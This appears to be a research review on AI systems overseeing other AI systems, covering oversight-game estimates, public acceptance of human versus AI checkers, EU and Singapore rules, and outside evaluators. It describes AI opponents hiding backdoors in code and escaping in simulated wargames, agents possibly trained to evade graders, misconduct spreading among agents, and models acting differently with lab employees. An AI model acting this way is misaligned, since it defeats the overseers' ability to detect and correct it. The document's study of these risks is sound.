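G is the overseer's rating at the game and R is its opponent's. Equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared skill at each game with general ability, for which they used models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. From this they calculated how well the best possible chain would do if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

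| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two AIs argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story about a fictional company | 9.4% |

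The overseer's results look far better in Debate than in the other games, but a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the overseer barely improved on guessing. Guessing almost never works in the other games.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If each round of oversight worked 99% of the time and one failure meant losing control permanently, the chance of getting through 69 rounds without a failure would be about half. This calculation uses a formula from the same paper and assumes that every round carries the same independent risk.

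These estimates come from a model and are not the odds that a laboratory's oversight will work. The researchers played out single steps and calculated the results of longer chains. They assumed that the trends they measured would continue in a straight line, that failures at different steps were unrelated, and that a system that had been successfully overseen could be trusted to oversee the next. They also told the AI opponents to misbehave, and this behavior may differ from misconduct that a model learned in training. The games were simple. People would often have spotted the hidden faults in the programs, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out.

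More encouragingly, in every game except Backdoor Code, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than its opponent's did. A laboratory might therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

Laboratories currently use simpler arrangements than such chains. OpenAI's coding agent and code reviewer, for instance, run on the same underlying model, so there is no 400-point gap between them. But using the same model makes shared blind spots more likely. A laboratory that picks a very different model may get a checker that is more independent but less skilled.

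Later experiments also bear on the chain's assumptions. Vaid's results show that AI agents can influence each other, so failures at different steps may well be related. Anthropic's AI researchers found a promising way for a weaker model to teach a stronger one, but it produced no significant gain in the company's production training. That was one method and one model, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that works in a small experiment will also work at the next link in the chain.

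### Nobody is accountable

Suppose the shop's AI agent writes a repair, an AI reviewer approves it, and the program then charges thousands of customers twice. The agent and the reviewer can't pay a fine, lose a licence or apologise in any way that matters. The shop's owner never saw the change and can blame the company that made the agent, which may reply that the owner chose to switch on automatic review.

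Adding a human overseer doesn't necessarily solve this, because the overseer may be there mainly to take the blame. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

Faas and colleagues studied how this feels to the overseer. In their experiment, 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone and chose what it should do in ten emergencies. An AI system could block some of the six possible actions as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

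People with a single option felt much less responsible for the crash than the others. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so even a small amount of real choice seems to matter. Participants who felt less responsible did not hold the drone's developer more responsible. Some of the responsibility disappeared, at least in their minds, which is close to what the critic fears.

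However, people with only one option also made better decisions, because the AI never blocked the correct action. A company could conclude in good faith that the safest design is one in which nobody feels responsible. The study measured feelings in a simulation without real consequences, and people can be legally or morally responsible without feeling that they are.

An AI overseer does not have to create this gap, because the people who set it up chose how readily the monitor raises alerts, how many logs staff would read and which actions the agent could take without asking. Gaube and colleagues recommend assigning such duties explicitly and at several levels. One person might be able to stop the system while it runs, another might look for patterns of failure over weeks, and a third might make sure the organisation meets its legal obligations. Each needs enough time, knowledge and authority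 to act.

Accountability also depends on good records. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which random audits deter misconduct only if the evidence survives. An AI overseer can leave a fuller record than a human who clicks "approve", but the record is of little use if no one outside the company can see it.

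### Which doubts hold up

Two of the objections are sound. AI checkers make mistakes, and they can share faults with the systems they check or favour work like their own. Knowing more about AI oversight should not remove these doubts, and a laboratory can answer them only by measuring error rates and using checkers that fail in different ways.

Two of the public's doubts are partly sound. Misconduct can spread among AI agents, but there is much less reason to think that AI overseers will join in, let alone conspire. There may also be nobody accountable for an AI overseer's decisions, but that depends on whether a company gives named people the duty and the power to act. People who distrust AI companies may reasonably doubt that the companies will do this.

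The claim that checking never ends is wrong when people can still judge the work, because they can test the final checker against answers they know. It is a serious objection when the work is beyond human judgement, which is where laboratories would most like to rely on AI overseers.

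## Does it change people's acceptance if a human, rather than another AI, does the checking?

The public may still want a human checker even if a laboratory shows that its AI overseer makes fewer mistakes than people do. Their reasons may have little to do with accuracy, such as wanting someone they can argue with or hold responsible. Experiments on hiring, fact-checking and public services help separate these reasons, although many of them change who makes a decision rather than who checks it.

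### Legitimacy, trust and use

Surveys measure legitimacy as a belief. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes it as whether people regard AI as an appropriate actor to fill a social role and influence others. Legitimacy in the normative sense means that an arrangement deserves that belief, and no survey can settle whether it does. For example, most people in a town might think their court is legitimate without knowing that the judge takes bribes.

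Trusting a system is also different from using it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a belief or attitude towards a system, and reliance as behaviour, meaning whether people accept or reject its output. Someone with no alternative may rely on a system they distrust. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) warn that the field often treats terms such as acceptance, attitude and trust as interchangeable.

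For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) surveyed 1,919 American job seekers. On a five-point scale, belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85, while intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. Respondents who considered AI hiring more legitimate were usually more willing to apply, but a company that sells many AI-checked coding agents still can't assume that its customers approve of the checking.

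### A human or an AI as the checker

Only one of the experiments below compares human with algorithmic review of an algorithm's decisions. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) asked why people subject to such decisions generally prefer a human reviewer. Their theory is that people want some control over the process, to improve their chances of a good outcome, and think a human is easier to influence. In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. Being able to interact with the reviewer also mattered, because it gave people influence and improved understanding.

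People want a reviewer they can persuade when their own case is being judged, but this reason for wanting a human applies poorly to much of what laboratories do. An overseer of software should be hard to influence, which is why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the AI that checks Claude Code's commands. The preference for human review probably matters most when an overseer's decision affects a person, for instance when a monitor flags a customer for misuse and the company suspends the account.

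People sometimes prefer an AI's help to a peer's when judging AI-written material. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, when GPT-2, an older language model, had written the rest. The students received advice from ChatGPT, from their peers or from experts in linguistics. They relied more on both ChatGPT and the experts than on their peers. But the students made the final estimate themselves, so the experiment measured how much they used the advice, not whether they would accept an AI's verdict.

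People can also accept AI answers too readily. Irons and colleagues had people judge whether an AI had extracted facts correctly from articles about threatened animals, after planting errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an AI-written explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more answers and noticed fewer errors.

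The same model wrote the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had asked it to justify each answer. This made it closer to an advocate than an independent checker, although it sometimes argued against a wrong answer. A monitor told to look for faults might have a better effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat people's comfort with an AI check as evidence that the check works.

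In fact-checking, labelling the checker as human rather than AI seems to make little difference to trust. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) told 291 American adults that either a human or an AI had marked a social media post as false. Participants saw either the contradicting evidence, the suspicious features of the wording, or no explanation. According to Penn State, where some of the researchers work, people assumed that an AI would be objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and these stereotypes cancelled out. A laboratory can't assume they will also cancel out for an AI monitor, because people may think spotting a forbidden command takes less judgement than assessing a news story, or may worry more about the consequences of missing one.

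In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles and had an AI check a human. In their simulation, 157 people planned a course schedule with an adviser who either made no mistakes or failed to notice an invalid choice. Some advisers worked alone, some asked an AI to verify the schedule, and some had an AI that monitored the conversation and stepped in by itself. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

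An adviser's mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but the AI that corrected it gained none. Trust in the adviser seemed to fall least with the automatic monitor, though the difference between the arrangements was not statistically significant. If people react the same way when an AI makes the mistake, a laboratory that publicises the mistakes its monitor catches may mainly remind people that its agents misbehave.

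### How much a human is worth to job applicants

The survey of job seekers by Wang and colleagues also contained the most precise measurement of how much human involvement adds to people's acceptance. It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented options that differ in several features. The researchers set the features at random and repeat the exercise many times to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick an option, without asking anyone to explain their choice.

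Each job seeker made eight choices between hiring systems. The systems differed in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what an applicant could do about it:

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
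| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants thus valued adding a human about as much as preventing two thirds of the wrongful rejections. Each description gave a single error rate for the whole system, so an applicant who took it literally had little reason to expect the version with a human to be more accurate. This weakens the obvious explanation that applicants expect the human to catch the AI's mistakes.

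Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by comparing systems with different error rates. Applicants valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they valued it only because it could correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The advantage of having a human involved didn't grow with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, 28.9 in the middle and 23.9 at the highest.

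Applicants also slightly preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applicants the AI had passed. Only the first could accept someone the AI suggested rejecting, yet this preference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. They acknowledge that applicants may instead lose faith in appeals when a system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for them. The appeals in the experiment were free and instant, unlike real ones.

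The experiment varied who decides on a job application, so its figures don't transfer directly to AI that checks AI. The bias audit was the tested feature most like an AI monitor, since both look for problems across many cases and neither gives individuals a way to complain, and it had the smallest effect. But the description didn't specify whether people or software would do the audit, and people might find a monitor that stops harmful actions more useful than a bias audit.

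Cutting an AI's wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% appears to make up for the absence of a human, at least on average across hypothetical choices. But a system that already wrongly rejects only 10% has less room to improve. If the same trend continued, removing every remaining error would add about 14 points, roughly half of what a human adds. Wang and colleagues caution against treating these effects as exchange rates, and nobody in the experiment saw a system that made no mistakes. Still, the calculation suggests that improving accuracy is a weaker substitute for a human when the AI is already good, which is the situation laboratories hope to be in.

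### When people are happy without one

Other experiments find much less attachment to human decision-makers. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision fully. Keeping a human in the loop increased uptake by another 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article on American consumers, argues that people are quite willing to let algorithms make decisions about them, especially if the algorithm has a practical advantage. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports that survey respondents chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time.

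*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, found fourteen studies that compared how fair people consider human and algorithmic decisions, with conflicting results. People tended to see humans as fairer at tasks that seem to need human skills, because they thought algorithms lacked intuition. But in one of the studies, people saw algorithms as fairer for high-impact decisions about health and justice. In another, adding human oversight made an algorithm seem fairer, though still less fair than a human deciding alone. People also saw an algorithm as fairer when they could overrule how it allocated resources.

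A human supervisor can reduce a system's credibility. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read the same investment report, labelled as the work of a human, an AI whose workings were hidden, an AI whose workings were open, or an AI under human supervision. The AI under human supervision had the lowest credibility, but the differences were small and the label did not affect how people invested. In a second experiment, the most important factor was the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it."

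These results are easier to reconcile if the human does a different job in each case. An investor wants a good forecast and has little use for a human who doesn't improve it. A rejected job applicant may also want someone to consider their circumstances, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people subject to a decision react differently from observers. Martin and Waldman found in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* that the importance of a decision also affects how legitimate people think an algorithm is. Checking whether a coding agent has rewritten a test looks more like forecasting than like judging a person, so the public may care less about having a human do it than the hiring results suggest. Monitoring an AI that designs its own successors is just as technical, but the stakes are far higher, and there is little basis for predicting how the public would react.

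### What happens when the risks become visible

People may accept AI in a role until they learn what handing over the work involves. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the responses of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare and bail. Some read about human officials and others about a helpful AI. A third set described the AI's benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks: the government might become unable to manage without the AI, people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or nobody might be able to work out how it reached them.

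The AI's benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also made people feel less in control. When the risks were added, trust fell below its level under human officials. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 on a seven-point scale under human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43. Depending on the risk, 65.6% to 70.5% of people then wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", because an AI that works well gets used more widely, which draws attention to the dangers of depending on it.

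The researchers measured trust and felt control, which they regard as foundations of democratic legitimacy, but did not ask whether AI had a right to make these decisions. The comparison was also uneven because no description added a paragraph on the failings of human officials. People who had just read that tax inspectors are often inconsistent and hard to challenge might have wanted fewer humans involved. The percentages show how people respond to a warning, and would probably be lower if people had read a balanced account.

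Still, all three warnings apply to an AI overseer. A laboratory's staff may lose the skill to check code once a monitor does it for them. A developer may have no way to contest the monitor's verdict, and it may be unclear why the monitor raised one alert and not another. Adding a second AI doesn't by itself remove these worries about the first, and may raise the same worries about the second. But the experiment didn't describe an AI with safeguards, so it can't show whether a well-tested monitor, a human inspector or both would have restored people's trust.

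Some evidence suggests a similar shift outside the laboratory. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers about using AI to make various decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations surveyed.

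Anything that happened in those 17 months could have contributed to the change, and opinion may have moved again since. But both studies are evidence against the idea that people will accept AI overseers simply by getting used to AI. Scepticism also affects legitimacy, and a laboratory can't fix that with more accurate software, because much of the scepticism is about who would be in control if the software failed.

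### A human who can do something

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, asks readers to imagine two hospitals that use the same AI, DocBot, to plan treatments. One applies the plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them and can change them. Most people would probably trust the second hospital more, and the article reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI.

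Supporters of a visible human can give good reasons for wanting one. A doctor may notice that a plan ignores something unusual about the patient. The patient can ask the doctor for an explanation, try to change the doctor's mind and complain if the treatment goes wrong. On this view, an AI overseer is a poor replacement even if it finds more errors, because people want a human to do more than find errors. Wang and colleagues' results lend this some support, since the job seekers saw an appeal as more than a way to fix mistakes.

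Critics reply that the trust is warranted only if the human can actually do these things. Suppose DocBot is right 90% of the time and the doctors are right 80% of the time. The doctors will struggle to tell which of its plans to overrule, and could make the treatment worse. If they don't understand how DocBot works, they can't explain its plan, and if the hospital forbids them to change it, patients have no reason to argue with them. Patients may still feel reassured, and so believe the hospital is more legitimate when it has done nothing to deserve that belief.

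People may be unable to reach even a human reviewer who has real authority. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of people applying for public services in the United States and India, found that applicants needed an explanation to challenge a refusal, but that an explanation alone was not enough. Some were afraid to challenge it, and others lacked access to legal knowledge. The study also questions the common assumption that human review is enough to make an algorithm's decisions accountable. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) said of AI in schools that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

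Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes an approach that depends less on the overseer's virtues. Laux argues that human overseers fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives, and that institutions should plan for this. The argument draws on democratic theory, in which building distrust into institutions, for example through elections and courts, gives citizens better grounds to trust them. Laux applies this idea to the people who oversee AI through six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

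Laux wrote these principles for human overseers, mainly in public institutions, but they are at least as useful for AI overseers. A laboratory could give a monitor a form of periodical mandate by letting its authority lapse every few months unless it passes new tests. It could also require monitors from different companies to agree before allowing a risky action, limit what any one monitor can approve, and publish each monitor's error rates. Justiciability would be harder to achieve because someone outside the company would need the power to challenge the monitor's decisions and get them changed.

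Laux also distinguishes overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect from those who correct it afterwards. At OpenAI, the AI that reviews coding agents' requests is the first kind of overseer, and the staff who receive alerts are the second. A laboratory that advertises "human oversight" may therefore have given the earlier and more powerful role to an AI.

In one respect, it is easier to act on distrust of an AI than of a person. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that human reviewers can lose their reputation by accepting bad work, while an AI reviewer has no reputation to lose but has a record that people can measure directly. A laboratory can also retest a monitor after every change, which few human reviewers would tolerate. Testing helps with doubts about competence but less with doubts about incentives, because a good score doesn't make the company that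 owns the monitor answerable to anyone.

Supporters of a visible human think better performance can't fully make up for the absence of a person, because it doesn't give anyone a hearing. On Laux's approach, better performance could count for a great deal, provided that outsiders can verify it and someone has to answer for the failures. The two views are closest when a decision affects a person directly. The owner of the shop with the faulty payment program might be content for an AI to reject a bad repair without any human involved. But if a monitor wrongly locked the owner out of the account, the owner would need to reach a person who could unlock it, however well the monitor had worked for other customers.

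## Do public views affect what regulators accept?

The law can require human oversight of AI, however well an AI overseer performs. The European Union has already passed such a law for some uses of AI. It is much harder to show that public doubts about AI overseers led to that law, or to any other.

### How opinion could reach the rules

Voters can replace politicians whose rules they dislike, but few are likely to choose a candidate because of how companies check their software. Those who did might struggle to find a party that agreed with them, since more Americans told AP-NORC that neither party would handle AI well than chose either one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that support for regulating AI in seven countries did not depend on whether people leaned left or right. Parties that compete mostly on left-right issues may therefore have little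 reason to take up AI regulation.

Politicians may also change a rule before an election because they fear how voters will react. This requires much less public attention, since a politician only has to believe that voters might care later. But the politician still has to guess what voters want, and polls on human control are so vague that supporters and opponents of AI monitors could each claim public support.

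Governments often invite comments on draft rules. In principle anyone can reply, but companies can pay people to do it, and they know technical details that officials need. When Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026, it drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. This gave companies a chance to influence the framework, though it is not necessarily weaker as a result, since the revision added ways to catch human reviewers who approve requests without thinking.

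Regulators and courts need people to accept their decisions. A regulator could face complaints, lawsuits and angry politicians if it approved an AI overseer that the public thought had no right to decide. But most AI monitors work out of sight inside companies, and people can't object to an overseer they have never heard of. Judges also have to apply the law as it stands, regardless of public opinion.

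Lundgren and Tallberg cite earlier research to argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, but their own survey did not test this. There is also no good evidence on how often public opinion changes AI policy. To find out, a researcher would need to know what people thought before a rule changed and exclude other explanations for the change. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI. Their paper, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, makes a good case that policymakers should pay attention to public opinion, but gives no example of a rule that changed because of it.

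### What people want, and what they get

Lundgren and Tallberg's study shows whether opinion and policy match. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults online, using a conjoint experiment like the one on hiring. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they were national or international.

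People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The gaps on the other two features were only about a quarter as large, and they varied between countries:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or technology firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
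| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the EU's approach to AI comes closest to the overall preferences they found. The American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to the market, is furthest from them and conflicts with Americans' own survey answers. Public opinion evidently doesn't turn into policy automatically, at least not quickly.

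The EU's closer match doesn't show that public opinion shaped its law either. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than four years before the survey, and the survey covered only one EU country, Germany. Influence may have run in either direction, or both the law and public opinion may reflect an older European preference for caution.

The study also partly supports the worry about elite bargaining. People with high incomes, high education levels and professional or managerial jobs were less inclined than others to put safety over innovation, although they were more supportive of government authority. If people like them negotiate the rules, the result may favour innovation more than the public would like. But these respondents were ordinary survey participants, not lawmakers.

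None of the three features concerned AI overseers. Someone who wants strict government rules might be happy for an AI to do the checking, or might want the rules to forbid it. For AI in the workplace, the setting closest to a laboratory's coding agents, people had no clear preference between government and technology firms.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey that included a more direct question about the industry's influence. Of the 1,690 American adults surveyed in June, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought they served both aims equally, and 33% were unsure. Among people with an opinion, almost two thirds thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies.

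In the same poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. The answers on independent review add up to 100% without a "not sure" option, so people with no view may have had to pick a side. Verasight did offer "not sure" when it asked whether the government or the companies should have the final say in safety disputes, and 35% chose it.

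A laboratory knows more than almost anyone about how well its AI monitors work, so lawmakers would naturally want its help in writing rules for them. But these results suggest that many people would distrust rules a laboratory helped write. Independent review is popular, but the question did not specify whether the reviewer could use AI or be an AI.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14, the AI Act's main rule on human oversight, applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Companies must design high-risk systems so that "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

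Suppose a bank uses one AI to decide on loans and a second AI to look for mistakes in those decisions. Staff review whatever the second AI flags. Article 14 does not mention this kind of arrangement, but it lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second and third columns below are inferences about how those abilities would apply to the bank:

| What a person must be able to do | How the second AI could help | What the bank's staff would still need |
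|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong | Read every decision and flag unusual ones | Knowledge of what both AIs tend to get wrong |
| Stay aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much | Slip in deliberate errors to test the staff | Time and willingness to disagree |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | Summarise the reasons for a decision | A way to check the summary |
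| Ignore, override or reverse a decision | Recommend a different decision | Authority to change it |
| Stop the system safely | Pause it when errors rise | A stop button that works |

An AI monitor can therefore help a company meet this duty, but it can't replace the person. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Article 26(2) also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, so the bank could not assign it to the second AI.

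That doesn't mean a person must approve every loan. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the law to mean that the right kind of oversight depends on how much risk remains after other precautions. People may be able to review harmless actions afterwards, but they need a chance to step in first if a mistake would be irreversible and the risk to someone's health, safety or rights unacceptable. A loan application that narrowly fails might need closer human attention than one that fails by a wide margin, because the AI is more likely to have got it wrong.

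The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so agreement between two AI systems would not be enough. The rule has some exceptions for policing and border control.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, takes a similar view in its non-binding guidance (2025). It acknowledges that human intervention in every decision is often impossible or undesirable, but holds that a person must be present at some point in the process and that people cannot hand over control completely. The less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks must be.

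*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with an older rule in the EU's data protection law against decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company might try to satisfy the older rule by having someone approve the AI's decisions without really looking at them. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a person who watches from a distance and rarely steps in, but knows when to, may satisfy it better than one who approves everything, and could provide better protection.

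### Can anyone tell whether the oversight is effective?

It is unclear how the bank would prove that its oversight works. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an AI system's actions as they happen and can stop or undo them. An agent that takes hundreds of steps a minute may act too fast for its overseer to follow. That speed gives companies a good reason to use AI monitors, but it also makes it doubtful that the person relying on them is really in charge.

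The company could produce the monitor's records as evidence. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), such records can support a claim of effective oversight but don't fulfil the duty by themselves. In the bank's case, a log showing that the second AI flagged 300 loans would be of little use to an inspector who didn't also know how many bad decisions it missed, what staff did about the 300, and whether they could have reached a different decision.

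Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that staff have been trained. This is cheap, but a company could pass with staff who never notice a mistake. Alternatively, researchers could watch people oversee the system and measure how often they catch its errors and correctly overrule it. This gives much better evidence, but it is expensive, and the results may not apply to another company, or to the same one after a software update.

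The second approach would suit AI monitors well. The bank could plant some wrong decisions among the real ones, then measure what share of them the monitor and the staff caught together. AESIA recommends a similar test, a "forced error" mode that checks whether users trust a system too much. A regulator would still have to decide whether the share caught was high enough, and Article 14 gives no figure.

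There is also a case for making some automated checks compulsory. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that an agent's training may have rewarded it for evading human or automated graders, so instructing it to accept oversight may not work. The paper recommends controls outside the agent that it can't bypass. A person reading alerts can't provide this protection alone, because some actions have to be stopped before the person sees them.

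### Much of this does not apply yet

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment is dated 8 July, was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)) and took effect on 27 July (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). Rules for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026).

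The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the official European standards can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The standard on human oversight was still in development.

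That standard could largely determine how much an AI monitor counts towards complying with Article 14 in practice. Few voters are likely to follow the committee that writes it, so public opinion may have very little influence on the decision, while technical experts may have a great deal.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that politicians also justified the delay by citing simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the changes did little except postpone them. Neither Raposo nor the Parliament's research service mentions public doubts about AI overseers as a reason. The delay in fact gives companies more time before they must put a person in charge.

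Even when Article 14 applies, it will not cover most of the AI overseers that laboratories use now. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, so the article would not normally cover OpenAI's code reviewer or the AI that checks Claude Code's commands. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, have applied since August 2025, but they do not include Article 14. The shop's owner could therefore let one AI approve another's repairs to the payment program, while the bank that refused the owner a loan would need a competent person to oversee its AI.

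According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because it does not change what the system is for. The bank therefore could not avoid that classification by involving its staff or, by the same logic, by adding an AI monitor.

### Singapore's advice on agents that monitor agents

Singapore's guidance, which is advice to organisations rather than law, deals with AI overseers much more directly and covers coding agents. IMDA reasons that people can't continuously watch everything agents do once there are enough of them, so it recommends "using agents to monitor other agents" as one of several automated checks.

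These checks are meant to complement human oversight. IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for unusual behaviour and for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data. A person can review a monitor's minor alerts later, but the agent may have to stop after a serious alert until someone has reviewed it. If the human supervisor is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

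IMDA also wants organisations to monitor the people who check AI agents, for example by measuring how often they overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. A very low refusal rate may mean that people are approving requests without reading them, so the very high approval rate among Claude Code's users is a possible warning sign.

One of the guidance's case studies describes Dayos, a software firm that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos sorts the requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% are simple and reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer examines a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, but Dayos will reconsider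 this as safeguards improve, including checks by several agents.

This last point is relevant to the public's doubts because it shows how an AI overseer could gradually take over work that people now reserve for themselves. The guidance does not set a level of accuracy at which that would be acceptable. Each organisation decides for itself, and the people affected may never hear about it.

IMDA's guidance would allow much of what OpenAI's AI reviewer does, such as approving an agent's requests to read files or run harmless commands. But IMDA would expect a person to approve requests to send payments or delete records.

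### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The most prominent recent proposal for checking AI laboratories relies on people from outside. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm that they had. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially secret, but could not remove a finding just because it made the company look bad.

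The proposal makes people responsible for the verdict, but they would probably need AI to help them reach it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. An AI could read the documents and estimate how often agents misbehave. But Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and an AI that searches logs can't replace a conversation with an engineer who has doubts about the work.

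The models may also behave differently with an evaluator. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour depending on whom they thought they were talking to, and were somewhat more cautious with employees of AI laboratories, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

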